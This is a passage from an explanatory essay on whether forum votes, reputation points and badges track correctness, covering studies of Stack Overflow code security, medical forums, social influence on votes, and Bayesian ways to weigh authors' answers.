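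Fischer and colleagues conclude that users can't rely on reputation to identify secure answers. That is right for a reader who needs one safe answer, because a third of trusted users' answers were insecure. But very high reputation scores did provide weak evidence of security, which votes and acceptance did not.

Two limits of the study affect all these figures. Answers counted as "secure" if they broke none of the listed rules, so some may have had other faults. The sample also includes only code that appeared on the site at least twice. People copy code that seems to work, so answers with code that failed immediately would have been less likely to be included.

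### Why voters missed the fault

The researchers' main explanation is that voters reward code that makes an error go away. A Java program stops with an error when it can't verify a server's certificate, the file that proves the server's identity. One way to remove the error is to make the program accept every certificate. The program then connects and the developer votes for the answer, but the program will now also connect to an impostor.

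Thirty-two answers contained nearly the same unsafe code, and askers had accepted 13 of them (41 per cent). One answer warned readers not to use the code in a real product, six others had a comment about the danger, and the remaining 25 had no warning.

The largest group of secure copies, by contrast, consisted of 65 answers to people whose Android apps could not log in to Facebook. The code was safe but usually did not solve the asker's problem, and askers accepted only 18 of the answers (28 per cent). These are only two groups, but they suggest that askers accepted answers when the error went away. Voters could also notice a visible failure. One user who pasted in stock code without reading the question received a downvote.

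Answers can also become outdated. Of the 17 insecure answers from 2008 and 2009, six used MD5 and four used an early version of TLS, the protocol for secure connections. According to the researchers, people did not find these to be broken until 2011 and 2012. Answers keep their votes when this happens, and older answers have had longer to collect them. But age is only part of the explanation, because recommendations of MD5 peaked in 2014, after its weakness was public.

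Finally, users had often earned their points on other subjects. One user with 17,700 points, an expert on Android, posted nine insecure pieces of code. Seven used an insecure version of TLS and two accepted every certificate. The researchers found no sign in the user's profile of an intention to mislead. Like Ana, the user seems to have been honest and knowledgeable about a related subject.

Fischer and colleagues suggest that Stack Overflow compute a separate score for each of a user's main tags. This would stop points from Android questions counting towards their encryption score. It would not help with the other two problems, because the encryption score would still consist of votes from people who were glad that an answer had removed an error.

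### Checks on other code

*Are Code Examples on an Online Q&A Forum Reliable?*, by Zhang, Upadhyaya and colleagues, found that highly voted Stack Overflow posts were not necessarily more reliable. The researchers used a program that learned from more than 380,000 Java projects how programmers normally use common library functions, then checked 217,818 posts for departures from that usage. It flagged about 31 per cent of them. Two of the researchers read 400 of the flagged posts and judged that 289 could harm a program that reused the code unchanged.

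Some of these faults can crash a program, but only in circumstances that a voter's quick trial may not include. For example, code that reads a file without first checking that it exists will work for a voter who has the file.

Licorish, Woodford and colleagues (2025), in *GBM Returns the Best Prediction Performance among Regression Approaches*, ran three automatic code checkers on Java code from answers and found faults in 50,717 pieces. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no association, acceptance had an association of −0.01 with the number of reliability faults, and an answer's score had one of −0.09. Answers with higher scores had very slightly fewer such faults. Their code was also slightly shorter, which could explain the difference, since shorter code has fewer places for a fault. Two thirds of the faults concerned readability, and only 75 out of nearly 780,000 concerned security,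 so the study is mostly evidence about how tidy the code is.

Stack Overflow's contents keep changing, so a result from one year may not hold in another. Jallow and Bugiel (2025), in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, repeated six earlier studies on newer data and got significantly different results for four. The other two both concerned the misuse of Java's encryption functions. Jallow and Bugiel suggest that only experts can find and fix errors in such a specialised subject. If so, most voters could not have found them either.

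One of the studies that Jallow and Bugiel repeated with newer data compared the reputation of users who had posted insecure Python code with that of users who had not. The original study adjusted users' points for how long they had been members and found no difference. Jallow and Bugiel also found none, with a Cliff's delta of 0.03. In C and C++, users who had contributed more versions of code had a slightly smaller share with security weaknesses, but activity explained only 3.6 per cent of the variation. Of the C and C++ code that had ever contained a weakness, 80.6 per cent had never been edited.

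A third repeated study compared accepted answers with other answers in C, C++ and Android code. In the newer data, the program flagged 7.72 per cent of accepted answers as insecure and 6.61 per cent of the others. However, Jallow and Bugiel checked a sample of the flagged answers by hand and found that 89 per cent were false alarms. The result is therefore very weak evidence about acceptance, and the hand-labelled Java answers remain the better evidence.

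All these studies looked for faults that people often miss when they try the code, so they are a hard test of votes. They don't show that votes fail to distinguish code that runs from code that doesn't.

### What reputation does predict

Reputation predicts approval much better than it predicts security. In *Predicting the perceived quality of online mathematics contributions from users' reputations*, Tausczik and Pennebaker (2011) studied MathOverflow, where 3,470 active users discussed advanced mathematics. They measured both the reputation users had earned on the site and the reputation they already had outside it. Both were consistently related to how highly other members rated a user's posts. The two were only moderately correlated, and each predicted ratings independently of the other.

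This study measured perceived quality through other members' ratings, and nobody checked whether the mathematics was right. Raters may have scored a post higher because they recognised a distinguished name. Still, the result for reputation outside the site is more interesting than a link between points and votes would be. Points come from votes, so the two could be linked just because some users' posts are always popular. A mathematician's reputation outside the site comes from a different audience and is a reputation in mathematics.

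Studies of acceptance have the same limit. *Features that Predict the Acceptability of Java and JavaScript Answers* reports that the author's reputation was among the features that best distinguished accepted answers on Stack Overflow, while the answer's votes made no difference. *ColdRoute* (2018) reports that about 70 per cent of accepted answers on Stack Exchange sites had the highest score in their thread. These results are hard to reconcile, but Licorish and colleagues found a moderate association of 0.34 between score and acceptance, which favours a link between them.

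Even when votes and acceptance agree, neither independently confirms the other. Voters partly follow the asker's choice, and *The Myopia of Crowds* (2016) warns that askers may rely on the order in which a site lists the answers. Askers and voters also tend to apply the same test, which is whether the error goes away. Code that accepts every security certificate passes that test for both, though it is insecure.

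Voters respond to qualities other than correctness. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to predict 317 million human judgements of texts, including votes and accepted answers on Stack Overflow and its sister site for mathematics. They compared predictions from stated criteria, some of which a program could check, with predictions from a language model trained on the texts and judgements. The trained model did better in every field, including programming and mathematics. People who examined the gap judged that it arose where work was novel, clearly written or surprising. Clear writing deserves votes, but a clear answer can be wrong. The data also include votes on answers to legal questions, but these too record what readers preferred and were not checked against the law.

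### Medical answers

Medicine is closer to the tax thread, because the person asking usually can't test the answer. Aboul-Fettouh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Social Media and Dermatology During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, collected 300 posts from two Reddit forums in which people uploaded a photograph of a skin problem and asked what it was. For each post, the researchers took the most upvoted comment that offered a diagnosis. Three dermatologists made their own diagnoses and graded the comment.

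In 31 per cent of cases the top comment gave a diagnosis that none of the three dermatologists had made. The comments' average accuracy was 3.28 out of 5. Matching any one of three doctors is an easy standard, particularly since all three agreed on only 52 per cent of the posts. The dermatologists also saw the comment when they graded the photograph, so it may have influenced them. But many photographs were poor, and some comments that matched none of the dermatologists may have been right.

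The researchers did not grade comments with fewer votes, so their figures measure how good the top comment was but not whether it was better than the others. As a rough guide to the quality of ordinary advice, *Accuracy of online discussion forums on common childhood ailments* (Farrell, 2018) found that 54.1 and 47.2 per cent of the advice on two forums for parents agreed with evidence-based medical sources. The complaints and sites were different, though, and a stricter standard could explain the whole gap between these figures and those for the top comments.

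Some findings are more encouraging. *Health Advice from Internet Discussion Forums* (Cole, Watkins and Kleine, 2016) examined 25 threads about HIV, diabetes and chickenpox. According to Aboul-Fettouh and colleagues, most of the information was of reasonable quality, whether or not it came from a doctor. Many people have first-hand experience of these conditions. A parent who has seen three children through chickenpox can recognise bad advice about it, but may never have seen a rare rash.

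Training in the subject did predict accuracy in *Evaluating the quality of social media content*, a study of posts about a liver disease. Health professionals' posts scored 2.35 out of 3, compared with 1.53 for practitioners of alternative medicine, 1.65 for other people and 1.63 for authors who did not identify themselves. The professional label separated good posts from bad ones far more sharply than points did among the Java answers. It would favour Ben on tax if his profile gave his profession, but it would also favour Cleo. Someone also has to verify the label, as the moderators of one of the skin forums do for doctors.

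### When votes indicate correctness

Votes are good evidence that an answer is right when voters can test the answer and the test would reveal any fault that matters. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how important the second condition is.

Suppose half of all answers to some kind of question are right, and every reader tries an answer before deciding whether to vote for it. The table shows how likely an answer is to be right after one reader has voted for it, and after five readers in a row have.

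| What the trial reveals | Readers who vote for a right answer (per cent) | Readers who vote for a wrong answer (per cent) | Chance it is right after one vote (per cent) | Chance after five votes (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fault is obvious | 80 | 20 | 80 | 99.9 |
| The fault doesn't show | 80 | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| The wrong answer is easier to use | 60 | 90 | 40 | 12 |

A few votes are nearly conclusive if the fault is obvious, but if it doesn't show, five thousand votes are no more informative than one. In the last row, each vote is evidence against the answer. Accepting every certificate could be an example, since it takes a few lines, while the safe solution takes more work and is easier to get wrong. In the Java sample as a whole, the scores looked more like the middle row. The last column also assumes that readers vote independently, and votes are less informative when voters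 follow one another.

Many questions on a photography forum belong in the first row. If Ana recommends a shutter speed for a moving child, a reader can try it within a minute and see whether the picture is blurred. The 90 per cent of her photography answers that readers liked are therefore evidence that she knows about shutter speeds. But votes could still mislead if she recommended a cleaning fluid that slowly stripped the coating from lenses, because the glass would look spotless when her readers voted.

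Her tax answers belong in the second row at best, because the tax office checks few returns, so her advice seems to work. Claiming the whole price also brings a larger refund than following Ben's advice would, which may put the question in the third row.

Some voters can check an answer without trying it. A mathematician can read through a proof, and an accountant can compare an answer with the rules. This is a reason to expect votes on MathOverflow to follow correctness more closely than votes on a skin forum, though Tausczik and Pennebaker's study can't confirm it. The same number of votes can therefore be stronger evidence of correctness on one forum than on another, depending on who votes.

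A vote based on testing an answer can also become outdated. In *Toxic Code Snippets on Stack Overflow* (2018), 57 of 87 people who copied code from the site said they had met problems with it, including outdated code. Someone who tried the code in 2012 and voted for it usually has no reason to come back and withdraw the vote. Votes should therefore count for less as they age, as posts do, and lose weight faster on subjects that change quickly, such as tax, than on slower ones, such as lenses.

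A site can find out which row a subject belongs in by having moderators check a sample of answers on that subject, including some that readers liked and some they didn't. Suppose they check 100 tax answers of each kind and find that 62 of the liked answers are right and 58 of the others. The site can then count each liked answer as 0.62 of a good answer, instead of a whole one, and each of the others as 0.58. With the same prior as before, Ana's estimate for tax becomes (6 + 2 × 0.62)/12, or 0.60. Ben, with nine liked answers out of ten, gets (6 + 9 × 0.62 + 0.58)/20, or 0.61.

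Before the check, the estimates from votes were 0.67 for Ana and 0.75 for Ben. Now they hardly differ from each other or from a newcomer's. If the moderators had instead found 90 of the liked answers and 30 of the others right, the estimates would be 0.65 for Ana and 0.72 for Ben. On a subject where the check comes out like the first one, the site has to judge Ben's knowledge from his training and what he wrote.

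## How popularity turns into apparent authority

The calculation about trial votes assumed that readers vote independently. On most sites they can't, because each reader sees earlier votes and those votes also decide which answer comes first, creating a feedback loop.

1. An answer gets an early vote.
2. The site moves it up the page.
3. More readers see it, and some of them vote for it.
4. The votes raise the author's score.
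5. The score appears beside the author's next post, whatever its subject, and makes readers a little more willing to vote for that post too.

### Two equal answers and one vote

Suppose Farah, another honest accountant, also answers the tax question. She says the same as Ben, just as clearly. The first voter happens to choose her answer, so it goes to the top. After that, 60 per cent of readers read only the top answer and the rest read both. Anyone who reads an answer has a 10 per cent chance of voting for it.

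If Farah's answer stays on top, the next 500 readers will give it about 50 votes and Ben's about 20. At ten points a vote, she gains 510 points, including the ten from her first vote, and he gains 200. Every reader judges what they read fairly, but fewer of them read Ben's answer.

Ben's answer may still catch up, since some people who read both will vote only for his. If the site lists tied answers in random order, Farah's answer ends up ahead about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent without the first vote.

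A week later someone asks how to insure a camera. Farah and Ben know the same amount about insurance and again write equally good answers, and this time neither gets a head start. But Farah's higher score makes readers slightly more likely to trust her, so they vote for her answer 12 per cent of the time. It ends up ahead about 61 per cent of the time, which raises her score again.

### Early votes

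In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested the effect of a first vote on a real site for sharing and discussing news links. For five months from December 2010, they gave some new comments an upvote or a downvote at random as soon as they appeared. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, 4,049 comments got an upvote, 1,942 got a downvote and 95,290 got neither. Users then rated these comments 308,515 times.

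The next person to see an upvoted comment was 32 per cent more likely to upvote it than if it had been left untouched. Upvoted comments finished with scores 25 per cent higher on average, and MIT News reports that they were 30 per cent more likely to reach a very high score. The comments to upvote were chosen at random, so differences in quality can't explain these results. Downvotes had no lasting effect on average. They attracted more downvotes, but also upvotes from people who seemed to be correcting an unfair score.

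An early vote could raise a score by changing readers' opinions or by attracting people who like to vote for things. Taylor (2013) explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that the researchers could distinguish these effects because they observed the same users many times. They found evidence that the early vote changed how people voted, but little sign that it attracted a different kind of voter.

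Upvotes attracted more upvotes in politics, business, and culture and society, but the researchers detected no such effect in economics, IT, general news or "fun". A tax question might count as either business or economics, so the experiment doesn't show how strong the effect would be in the tax thread.

*Meta*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the site in the experiment did not sort comments by popularity. The experiment therefore left out the second step of the loop, and the post predicts that the bias would be worse on sites that do sort.

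*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) reports a similar experiment on Reddit, which does sort by score. The researchers randomly gave each of 93,019 posts an upvote, a downvote or no vote. Not counting those votes, upvoted posts had final scores 11 per cent higher on average and were 25 per cent more likely to reach a score of 2,000. Downvoted posts had final scores 5 per cent lower. Among 96,486 comments, an upvote did not reliably raise the average score, but a downvote lowered it by 37 per cent.

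The 11 per cent is smaller than the 25 per cent on the unsorted site, so these results don't support the idea that sorting always makes an early upvote more powerful. The effect may be smaller because Glenski and Weninger cast many of their votes up to an hour late, after other people had voted. The lasting harm from downvotes is consistent with sorting, since Reddit shows only the top 200 comments by default and a comment that sinks early may never be seen by anyone who would correct its score. The averages are also uncertain because a few posts have enormous scores.

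A first vote probably can't make just anything popular. In a 2006 experiment, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let 14,341 people listen to unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Eight separate groups each saw only their own group's download counts, and different songs became hits in different groups. But the songs that people liked best without seeing any counts rarely did badly, and the ones they liked least rarely did well. Readers' own judgement would do less to keep Ana's wrong answer from the top of the tax thread, because it is harder to tell that a tax answer is wrong than to tell whether you like a song.

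### Position on the page

In August 2009, Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, stopped listing answers with equal scores oldest first and began listing them in random order. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, used the change to measure the effect of position alone, with about 200,000 Stack Overflow votes from before it and 2.8 million from after. When two answers had the same score, the older one was up to 30 per cent more likely to get the next vote if the site always listed it first than if the order was random. The advantage was larger when the page had more answers.

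The researchers also ran an experiment in which paid workers chose "the most correct" of two or eight answers to questions about English usage. One group saw the answers in random order without scores. The other saw them ranked from highest to lowest by scores the researchers had made up. With eight answers, both groups favoured those near the top. Among people who saw the fake scores, 68 per cent chose from the top half of the list, compared with the 50 per cent expected if position made no difference.

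Showing the scores strengthened the preference for the top answers. But after the researchers controlled for position, an answer's apparent popularity had a negligible effect. A vote total therefore seems to influence readers mainly by affecting what they read first, as it did for Farah. The workers, who earned 50 cents for ten questions, may have read less carefully than someone with a tax bill, although votes on Stack Overflow showed a similar pattern.

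### From the answer to the author

The last step of the loop is harder to measure. Authors with high scores may get more votes because readers defer to them or because they write better answers. Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019), in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, tried to separate these effects on Stack Exchange sites using instrumental variables, a method from economics. The method requires a factor that affects an author's standing but can't affect votes on the answer in any other way, so any link between that factor and the votes must come from the author's standing.

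Compared with an instrumental-variable analysis, ordinary regression, which measures only how things vary together, understated the effect of an author's gold badges on votes by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2 and the effect of being listed first by up to 1.9. It overstated the effect of early votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, presumably because good answers attract votes both early and late. The type of badge mattered more than the reputation score, and all the effects differed between communities. The instrumental-variable estimates assume that the chosen variables affect votes only through standing, which the data can't confirm.

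The effect of badges matters because users can earn them without showing knowledge of a subject. Stack Overflow awards gold badges for a long record of good answers on one subject, but also for asking a question that 10,000 people view or visiting the site on 100 consecutive days. The site shows the number of gold badges an author has beside their answer, but not what the badges were for.

*Who Is Authoritative?* (Paul, Hong and Chi, 2012) describes Quora's PeopleRank system, which ranked an answer higher if its author had written good answers before and gave more weight to votes from such authors. Farah's insurance answer could therefore start above Ben's before anyone had read either. Some Quora users worried that the system would perpetuate itself.

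*Measuring User Influence in Twitter* (2010), by Meeyoung Cha and colleagues, compared millions of accounts by how many followers they had and how often other people retweeted and mentioned them. The rankings by followers and by retweets had a correlation of 0.55 across all accounts, but only 0.12 among the 10 per cent with the most followers. Within that group, follower count was a poor guide to how often people retweeted an account.

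The researchers also looked at three big news subjects of 2009: Iran's election, swine flu and the death of Michael Jackson. Accounts that were very influential on one tended to be influential on the others. News organisations cover many subjects, which may explain part of this overlap, but the last step of the loop would also produce it.

In 2009, Twitter mostly showed people posts from accounts they followed. In 2023, the company said about half of the posts in its main feed came from accounts the reader did not follow. A follower count therefore limits an author's reach less than it used to, and the first reactions to each post probably matter more. The follower count still appears beside the author's name when a post reaches a stranger.

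### What readers do with the cues

Paul and colleagues interviewed ten active Quora users about how they judged one another. One said that someone whose profile lists them as an astrophysicist and who answers questions about astrophysics probably knows the subject. That is a sensible way to use a credential if the credential is true and the question is about astrophysics.

One interviewee looked for people who voted for the things she would have voted for herself. The same habit of trusting people who agree with you would lead the asker to trust Ana. Another interviewee said that people with many followers get votes even for answers that don't make sense, and that once a long answer has many votes, nobody sees the others. One man voted for acquaintances so that they would notice his name. A sample of ten people is too small to show how common any of this is.

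*Effects of Online Reputation Mechanisms on Perceived Credibility and Health Decision Making* (Link, 2013) measured the influence of each cue separately. Twenty students read 96 short answers to questions about sick pets. A box beside each answer showed star ratings for the answer and for its author, and whether the author was a vet, owned the same kind of pet or owned a different kind. The table gives the effect of each cue as Cohen's f, where 0.1 is small, 0.25 is medium and 0.4 is large.

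| Cue | Trust in the answer | Perceived accuracy of the answer | Believability of the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the answer | 0.94 | 1.04 | 0.27 |
| Rating of the author | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.79 |
| Author's stated background | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.16 |

Being a vet had the least influence on all three judgements, although it was the only cue about topical knowledge. There are reasons not to read too much into this. Each answer was a single sentence, so the students had little else to go on. Pilot participants for a second experiment were unsure what to make of the word "veterinarian". Authors also fill in their own backgrounds, so it is reasonable to discount those claims somewhat.

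In that second experiment, 55 students chose between three treatments for a pet. For example, forum members might say that one drug reduced the chance of infection by 90 per cent with virtually no side effects, while others cut it by 70 or 50 per cent and had more side effects. Everyone chose the best treatment when highly rated authors recommended it. When highly rated authors recommended a worse treatment, some students chose that instead, though less often when it was the worst of the three. Students who followed the ratings were also more confident than those who followed the figures.

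This isn't necessarily a mistake. A careful reader might well doubt the 90 per cent figure because it came from authors with poor ratings. Whether the students were right depends on whether the ratings reflected the authors' knowledge.

Sauls (2018), in *Perceived Credibility of Information on Internet Health Forums*, showed 362 people a reply to someone with an injured head or wrist. Readers who saw the reply with 4.5 stars found it more credible than those who saw it with 1.5 stars (3.32 against 3.10). They also rated its author's intellectual ability higher (4.90 against 4.44), even though the stars were for the post. Spelling mistakes affected both judgements more than the stars did.

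Sauls asked 220 readers what they had relied on. Forty-seven mentioned spelling and only seven mentioned the stars. Readers may therefore be influenced by an author's popularity without noticing, so asking them to ignore it may not help much.

Readers distinguish popularity from expertise when a site labels them separately. Fadel, Jensen and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Examination of Peer vs. Expert Advice in Online Forums*, had 231 people choose between answers with the text hidden. Participants saw only whether a recognised expert, the asker and the community had each endorsed or rejected the answer. For advice about retirement savings, an expert's endorsement multiplied the odds of choosing an answer by 17, and the community's by about 6. For restaurants, the effects were about equal, at 6.0 for the expert and 6.6 for the community.

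A tax question is more like a question about retirement savings than one about restaurants, so Ana would probably want an expert's opinion, but her forum shows only the community's. If she treats a high score as a sign of expertise, she will give it more weight than she would if she saw it as a measure of popularity.

Readers also react to an author's employer. *Influence of Enthusiastic Language on the Credibility of Health Information* (König and Jucks, 2019) reports an experiment in which 270 readers of a German health forum post considered its author less manipulative if he said he worked for a university than if he said he worked for an industry lobby. An enthusiastic style made him seem less knowledgeable and more manipulative. A line on Cleo's profile about who pays her would therefore help readers somewhat, but she would have to write it herself.

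Choi and Lee (2025), in *Perceived Importance and Predictive Power*, asked 598 users of question-and-answer sites how important various criteria were. The quality of the answer came first, at 4.32 out of 5, and the author's knowledge and commitment scored 4.19. But neither rating predicted how much people trusted the information on these sites. The strongest predictor was "community reputation", meaning the reputation of the whole site as a source.

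The survey compared what people consider important with how much they trust such sites in general, and it didn't ask anyone to judge an actual answer. It therefore can't show that people say they care about knowledge and then ignore it. Someone might rate knowledge as very important because they doubt that most authors have it. The result does suggest that a site's good reputation can make all its authors seem more credible, including new ones.

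### Language models as readers

Many people now ask chatbots their questions, and a chatbot may answer by searching the web and summarising a thread. Votes can influence that summary in two ways.

One way popularity turns into apparent authority is through training. To train GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI collected web pages from Reddit links with a score of at least three. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset contains 385,000 pairs of Reddit replies on subjects from cooking to legal advice, and labels the higher-scoring reply in each pair as the better one. It includes only pairs in which the winning reply was not the older, which removes one advantage of answering early. But a model trained on these pairs still learns what voters liked, and can reproduce their preferences without seeing a vote count.

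The second is through the text of the thread, which may include scores, badges and claims like "I'm an accountant". *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested something similar by asking models to compare two answers after telling them that a large majority of people preferred one. Many of the models tended to choose the supposedly popular answer. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) found that models judging conflicting web pages relied heavily on how closely a page matched the question and largely ignored signs that people value, such as scientific references.

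Neither experiment used forum threads, and both tested models that are now old, so they are weak evidence about current chatbots. Anyone can test this more directly by giving a chatbot the tax thread twice, once with the real scores and names and once with Ana's and Ben's swapped. If its advice changes while the text of the answers stays the same, the chatbot is following Ana's and Ben's standing.

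### Manufactured standing

People can also exploit this loop on purpose. In a vote ring, members agree to vote for one another's posts. They don't need many votes, because the experiments show that even a single early vote can change the outcome. Sinan Aral, a researcher on the 2013 experiment, warned in the MIT News report that political operatives and marketers could profit from making things look more popular than they are.

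People buy and sell such votes. In 2024, researchers identified about 4.5 million probably fake stars on GitHub, a software site where users give projects stars. Most projects with fake-star campaigns were short-lived and distributed malicious software. For other projects, the fake stars attracted real ones for less than two months and then became a liability. Purchased popularity seems to wear off when people can try the product, but tax advice is harder to test.

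People can also buy an account with a good score and history that someone else earned or, in one case, a mark of status from the site itself. The blue tick on Twitter, now X, once meant that the company had confirmed who a well-known account belonged to, but since 2023 anyone can get one with a paid subscription. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because it considered the tick deceptive.

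The easiest way to manipulate a reputation score requires no accomplices. Suppose Cleo spends a year correctly answering 200 easy questions about lens caps and memory cards, then recommends her tax scheme. Under the beta reputation formula, her score is 201/202, or 0.995, and her first bad tax answer lowers it to 201/203, or 0.990. If the site scores tax answers separately, her tax score starts at 0.5 and drops to 0.33 after that answer.

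Counting reputation by subject is also fair to innocent members. When an account with a long record on one subject starts posting confidently about another, its owner may have sold it, but Ana's honest posts fit the same pattern. If answers about memory cards earn no credit on tax, the site doesn't have to accuse anyone.

### Designs that keep the signals apart

The simplest design is to hide scores at first. Reddit, for example, lets a forum's moderators hide a comment's score for a period after it is posted. Glenski and Weninger describe a study by Wu and Huberman of two sites, one of which hid earlier ratings until a user had voted. Opinions on that site followed regular patterns, while opinions on the site with visible ratings tended to become either neutral or polarised. The sites may also have differed in other ways.

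Burghardt and colleagues' results suggest that hiding the number is not enough if the site still sorts by it. In an experiment that Glenski and Weninger also describe, Lerman and Hogg found that random order produced the least biased ratings but could show readers a lot of uninteresting content. Sorting by popularity produced inconsistent results, because small early differences had large effects.

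A site could show answers in random order for a limited time. If the tax thread did so for its first 100 readers, Farah's one early vote would leave her answer ahead in the end about 59 per cent of the time, down from 81 per cent. However, those 100 readers would be as likely to see Ana's answer first as Ben's. Dev and colleagues also suggest hiding authors' standing until a reader has voted, but they call for research on how well this would work.

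Badges for each subject would stop a user's reputation on lenses from counting towards their posts about tax. Stack Overflow already has them, but a gold badge requires at least 200 answers on a subject and a combined score of 1,000, so Ben, with his twelve posts, would not qualify. The badges also depend on votes, so on a subject where voters can't recognise errors, a badge would label a popular author an expert. Fadel and colleagues' results suggest that readers would take that label very seriously. On such subjects, a site should base badges on answers that moderators have checked or on qualifications it has verified.

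Since 2022, LessWrong readers have been able to vote separately on a comment's quality and on whether they agree with it, two judgments that an upvote usually combines. Agreement votes don't affect the order of comments or the author's score. A reader could therefore reward Ana for a clear and friendly post while marking it as wrong. But a forum full of photographers who deduct everything would agree with her. Votes on LessWrong also count for more when they come from members with higher scores, whatever the subject, so part of the loop remains. Measuring the benefit would take an experiment that gave some threads one kind of vote and others both.

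X's Community Notes uses a mathematical model to prevent a large group from winning by numbers alone. The model predicts each rating as

rating = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

Here μ is the average rating, i(u) is how generous rater u is, and f(u) and f(n) place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints that the program infers from past ratings. The term i(n) is how helpful people find the note after allowing for viewpoint, and it mainly determines whether X shows the note.

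Suppose the tax thread used the same system, and 80 per cent of its voters were photographers and 20 per cent were accountants. Ana's answer is approved by 90 per cent of the photographers and 10 per cent of the accountants. Ben's is approved by 60 per cent of each group.

| | Approval from all voters (per cent) | Average of the two groups (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's answer | 74 | 50 |
| Ben's answer | 60 | 60 |

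Ana wins an ordinary vote, and Ben wins if the two groups count equally, which is roughly what the model achieves.

There is some evidence that this produces accurate notes. In 2024, Matthew Allen and colleagues reported in the medical journal *JAMA* that they had judged 97.5 per cent of a sample of 205 notes about covid vaccines to be entirely accurate. They did not compare these with notes that X had rejected, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy comes from the model and how much from the people who write notes.

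The system also can't infer people's viewpoints unless many people rate many posts. On a forum with three accountants, it might never detect that they form a group. The groups it finds are the ones that disagree most often, which on a photography forum may be the owners of two rival camera brands. If both groups deduct everything on their taxes, a wrong answer about tax would win approval from both.

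## Combining the author with the evidence in the post

Once the asker has an estimate of each author's reliability on tax, she can weigh their answers instead of counting them. Suppose she returns to the forum to ask whether she can deduct a lens she bought the year before her first paid job. Ana and Dev say yes, and Ben says no. Their reliabilities are still 0.545, 0.56 and 0.86, the figures from the model that combines sincerity and knowledge.

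### Weighing answers instead of counting them

If the true answer is no, the chance of getting these three replies is 0.455 × 0.44 × 0.86, or 0.172. If it is yes, the chance is 0.545 × 0.56 × 0.14, or 0.043. An asker with no prior opinion should therefore consider "no" about four times as likely as "yes", which makes it 80 per cent probable.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each author then adds a weight to the answer they support:

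weight = ln[q / (1 − q)]

| Author | Answer | Reliability (q) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | 0.545 | 0.18 |
| Dev | yes | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Ben | no | 0.86 | 1.82 |

"Yes" has a total of 0.42 and "no" has 1.82. The difference, 1.39, is the log odds in favour of "no", which again converts to a probability of 80 per cent. A head count would favour "yes" by two to one. Counting points would also favour "yes", since Ana has 40,000 and Ben has hardly posted.

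An author who is right half the time has a weight of zero. It would take eleven authors like Ana, answering independently, to outweigh Ben. The asker's own opinion is one more term in the sum. If she had started 80 per cent sure the answer was "yes", the three replies would leave her at about 50 per cent.

An author whose reliability is below one half has a negative weight. Cleo's is −0.66, so a "yes" from her would count in favour of "no". *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao et al., 2015) describes research that uses negative weights to learn from very bad sources. This works when a source is reliably wrong, but Cleo recommends her scheme whether or not the scheme works, so a weight of zero is better for her whenever she has something to sell.

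The result is only as accurate as the reliabilities. Estimates based on votes alone put Ana's tax knowledge at 0.67 and Ben's at 0.75. If both had a sincerity of 0.95, their reliabilities would be 0.65 and 0.725, and the same three replies would make "no" only 53 per cent probable.

### When authors copy one another

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the authors answer independently. If Dev copied Ana, Dev would have said yes whatever the truth was, so Dev's weight should be zero and "no" becomes 84 per cent probable. If there is an even chance that Dev copied her, the weight is 0.08 and the probability of "no" is 83 per cent.

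The change is small because Dev's answer had little weight to begin with. It is much larger when many people answer. Suppose fourteen more photographers, each as reliable as Ana, also say yes. If all fifteen worked out the answer for themselves, "yes" is 71 per cent probable despite Ben's answer. If the fourteen copied Ana, their answers add no evidence, and "no" is still 84 per cent probable. Both figures leave out Dev's answer.

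Copying is hard to see, but shared mistakes are evidence of it. Suppose two authors each state the right depreciation rate 90 per cent of the time and otherwise pick one of ten wrong rates at random. If they work independently, they give the same wrong rate once in a thousand cases. If one copies the other, they do so once in ten. A shared wrong rate is therefore 100 times as likely if one copied the other, while a shared right rate is only about 1.1 times as likely.

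*Data Fusion* (2015) describes methods that use this difference to estimate the probability of copying between each pair of sources. In its example, two of five sources copy a third, so a simple vote gets three researchers' affiliations wrong. Shared mistakes are weak evidence of copying on a yes-or-no question, where there is only one way to be wrong. Li and colleagues add that this evidence fails when people copy from a good source, because they then share few mistakes.

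Authors can also make the same mistake without copying one another. Pochampally, Das Sarma and colleagues (2015), in *Fusing Data with Correlations*, give the example of programs that extract facts from web pages by the same rules. The photographers may all have picked up the same habit from their trade without reading one another's posts. A program could look for groups of authors who tend to make the same mistakes and give each group roughly the weight of one member.

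### Estimating answers and reliability together

If nobody has checked earlier answers, a program can try to estimate the authors' reliability from the answers alone. Computer scientists call this truth discovery. The general procedure in the survey by Li and colleagues has four steps.

1. Give every author the same weight.
2. For each question, take the answer with the most weight behind it as true.
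3. Score each author by how often they gave those answers, and turn the score into a new weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

Suppose two accountants and three photographers all answer the same ten yes-or-no tax questions. The accountants get all ten right and each photographer gets four wrong. The table compares scattered mistakes, where the photographers are never all wrong on the same question, with shared mistakes, where all three get the same four questions wrong. Each author starts with one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one, so that no score is exactly 1.

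| | Scattered mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the program gets right | 10 | 6 |
| Estimated reliability of an accountant | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Estimated reliability of a photographer | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Weight of an accountant | 2.40 | 0.34 |
| Weight of a photographer | 0.34 | 2.40 |

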